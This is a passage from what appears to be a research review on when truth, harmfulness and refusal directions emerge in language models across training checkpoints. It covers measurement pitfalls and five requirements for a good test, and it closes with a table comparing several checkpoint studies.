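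Tasks emerged in a similar order across models. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder reasoning. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts.

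Researchers could estimate when safety directions form by running the same tasks at the checkpoints where they look for truth or harmfulness. If truth became readable after models learned to change verb forms but before they learned to translate, and this held in several model families, that would be good evidence that it develops at a particular stage of capability, even if the models needed very different amounts of text to get there. Liu and colleagues didn't test safety representations, so we don't know whether these have a stable place in the order.

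A comparison of when truth and grammar emerge in training should use the same kind of measurement for both, either probes or behaviour. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 297, while the model's preference for the correct verb improved fastest around step 1,414. A researcher who compared a truth probe with grammatical behaviour could therefore find that truth came early merely because probes often detect information before it affects the output.

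The choice of threshold also matters. The similarity between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a certain fraction of each model's best score. A weak model can reach half of its best score while still being bad at the task. The halfway points for facts and truth in Pythia-6.9B have this problem, so they may be useful within that model but not for comparing it with others. Fixed thresholds are hard to match across metrics, because no particular AUROC corresponds to 80% accuracy. Repeating the comparison with several thresholds would show whether the order depends on the choice.

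An order of emergence also can't show whether any change was abrupt. Liu and colleagues say "emergence" happens when a score first crosses a threshold, however slowly it rises. Other researchers use the word for sudden changes, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that its meaning is still disputed.

### Requirements for a good test

A study that could date a direction, and show whether it formed gradually, would need five things:

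1. *Dense checkpoints.* Researchers can first find the interval that contains most of the rise, then add checkpoints inside it.
2. *A matched capability.* They need to measure it at the same checkpoints, with the same kind of test and preferably on the same material. For truth, this could be knowledge of the facts in the test statements.
3. *A starting baseline.* For pretraining, this is the score with random weights, and for refusal it is the base model. A baseline that uses only surface cues is also valuable. In the verb test, a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with about 93% for the probe.
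4. *A causal test at each checkpoint.* This means steering or ablating the checkpoint itself, with a direction computed from it and a random direction for comparison.
5. *Several training runs.* Wang and colleagues trained each probe with three random seeds, but this only measures noise in the probe. Showing that the timing is typical takes several models that started from different weights, with a separate curve for each.

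The table applies these requirements to the main checkpoint studies of the three directions.

| Study | Dense checkpoints | Matched capability | Starting baseline | Causal test at each checkpoint | Several training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues: truth, Pythia-6.9B | Partly (15) | Yes | Yes | No | No, only in the toy model |
| Pace and colleagues: harmfulness, Olmo 3 | Partly (39, unevenly spaced) | No | Yes | No, steered only the finished model | No |
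| *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*: refusal, OLMo 2 | No (5 released versions) | No | Yes | Yes, by ablation | No |
| SafeEvo: refusal circuits, Llama-3-8B | Yes, within SFT | No | Partly, no control search | Partly, circuits optimised for the effect | No |

None of these studies fully meets more than two of the requirements. For truth and harmfulness, filling most of the gaps would take little compute, because the checkpoints are already public. Ravulapalli and Chadha did all their probing and steering on a single machine with eight GPUs, and downloading the weights took most of the time. Repeating pretraining takes much more compute, so evidence from several runs will probably come from small models first.

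For refusal, researchers would need to run the fine-tuning themselves to save checkpoints often enough. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so they could also repeat it with several seeds. But if every run started from the same base model, the results would show how much the timing varies between fine-tuning runs, not how much it varies between base models.
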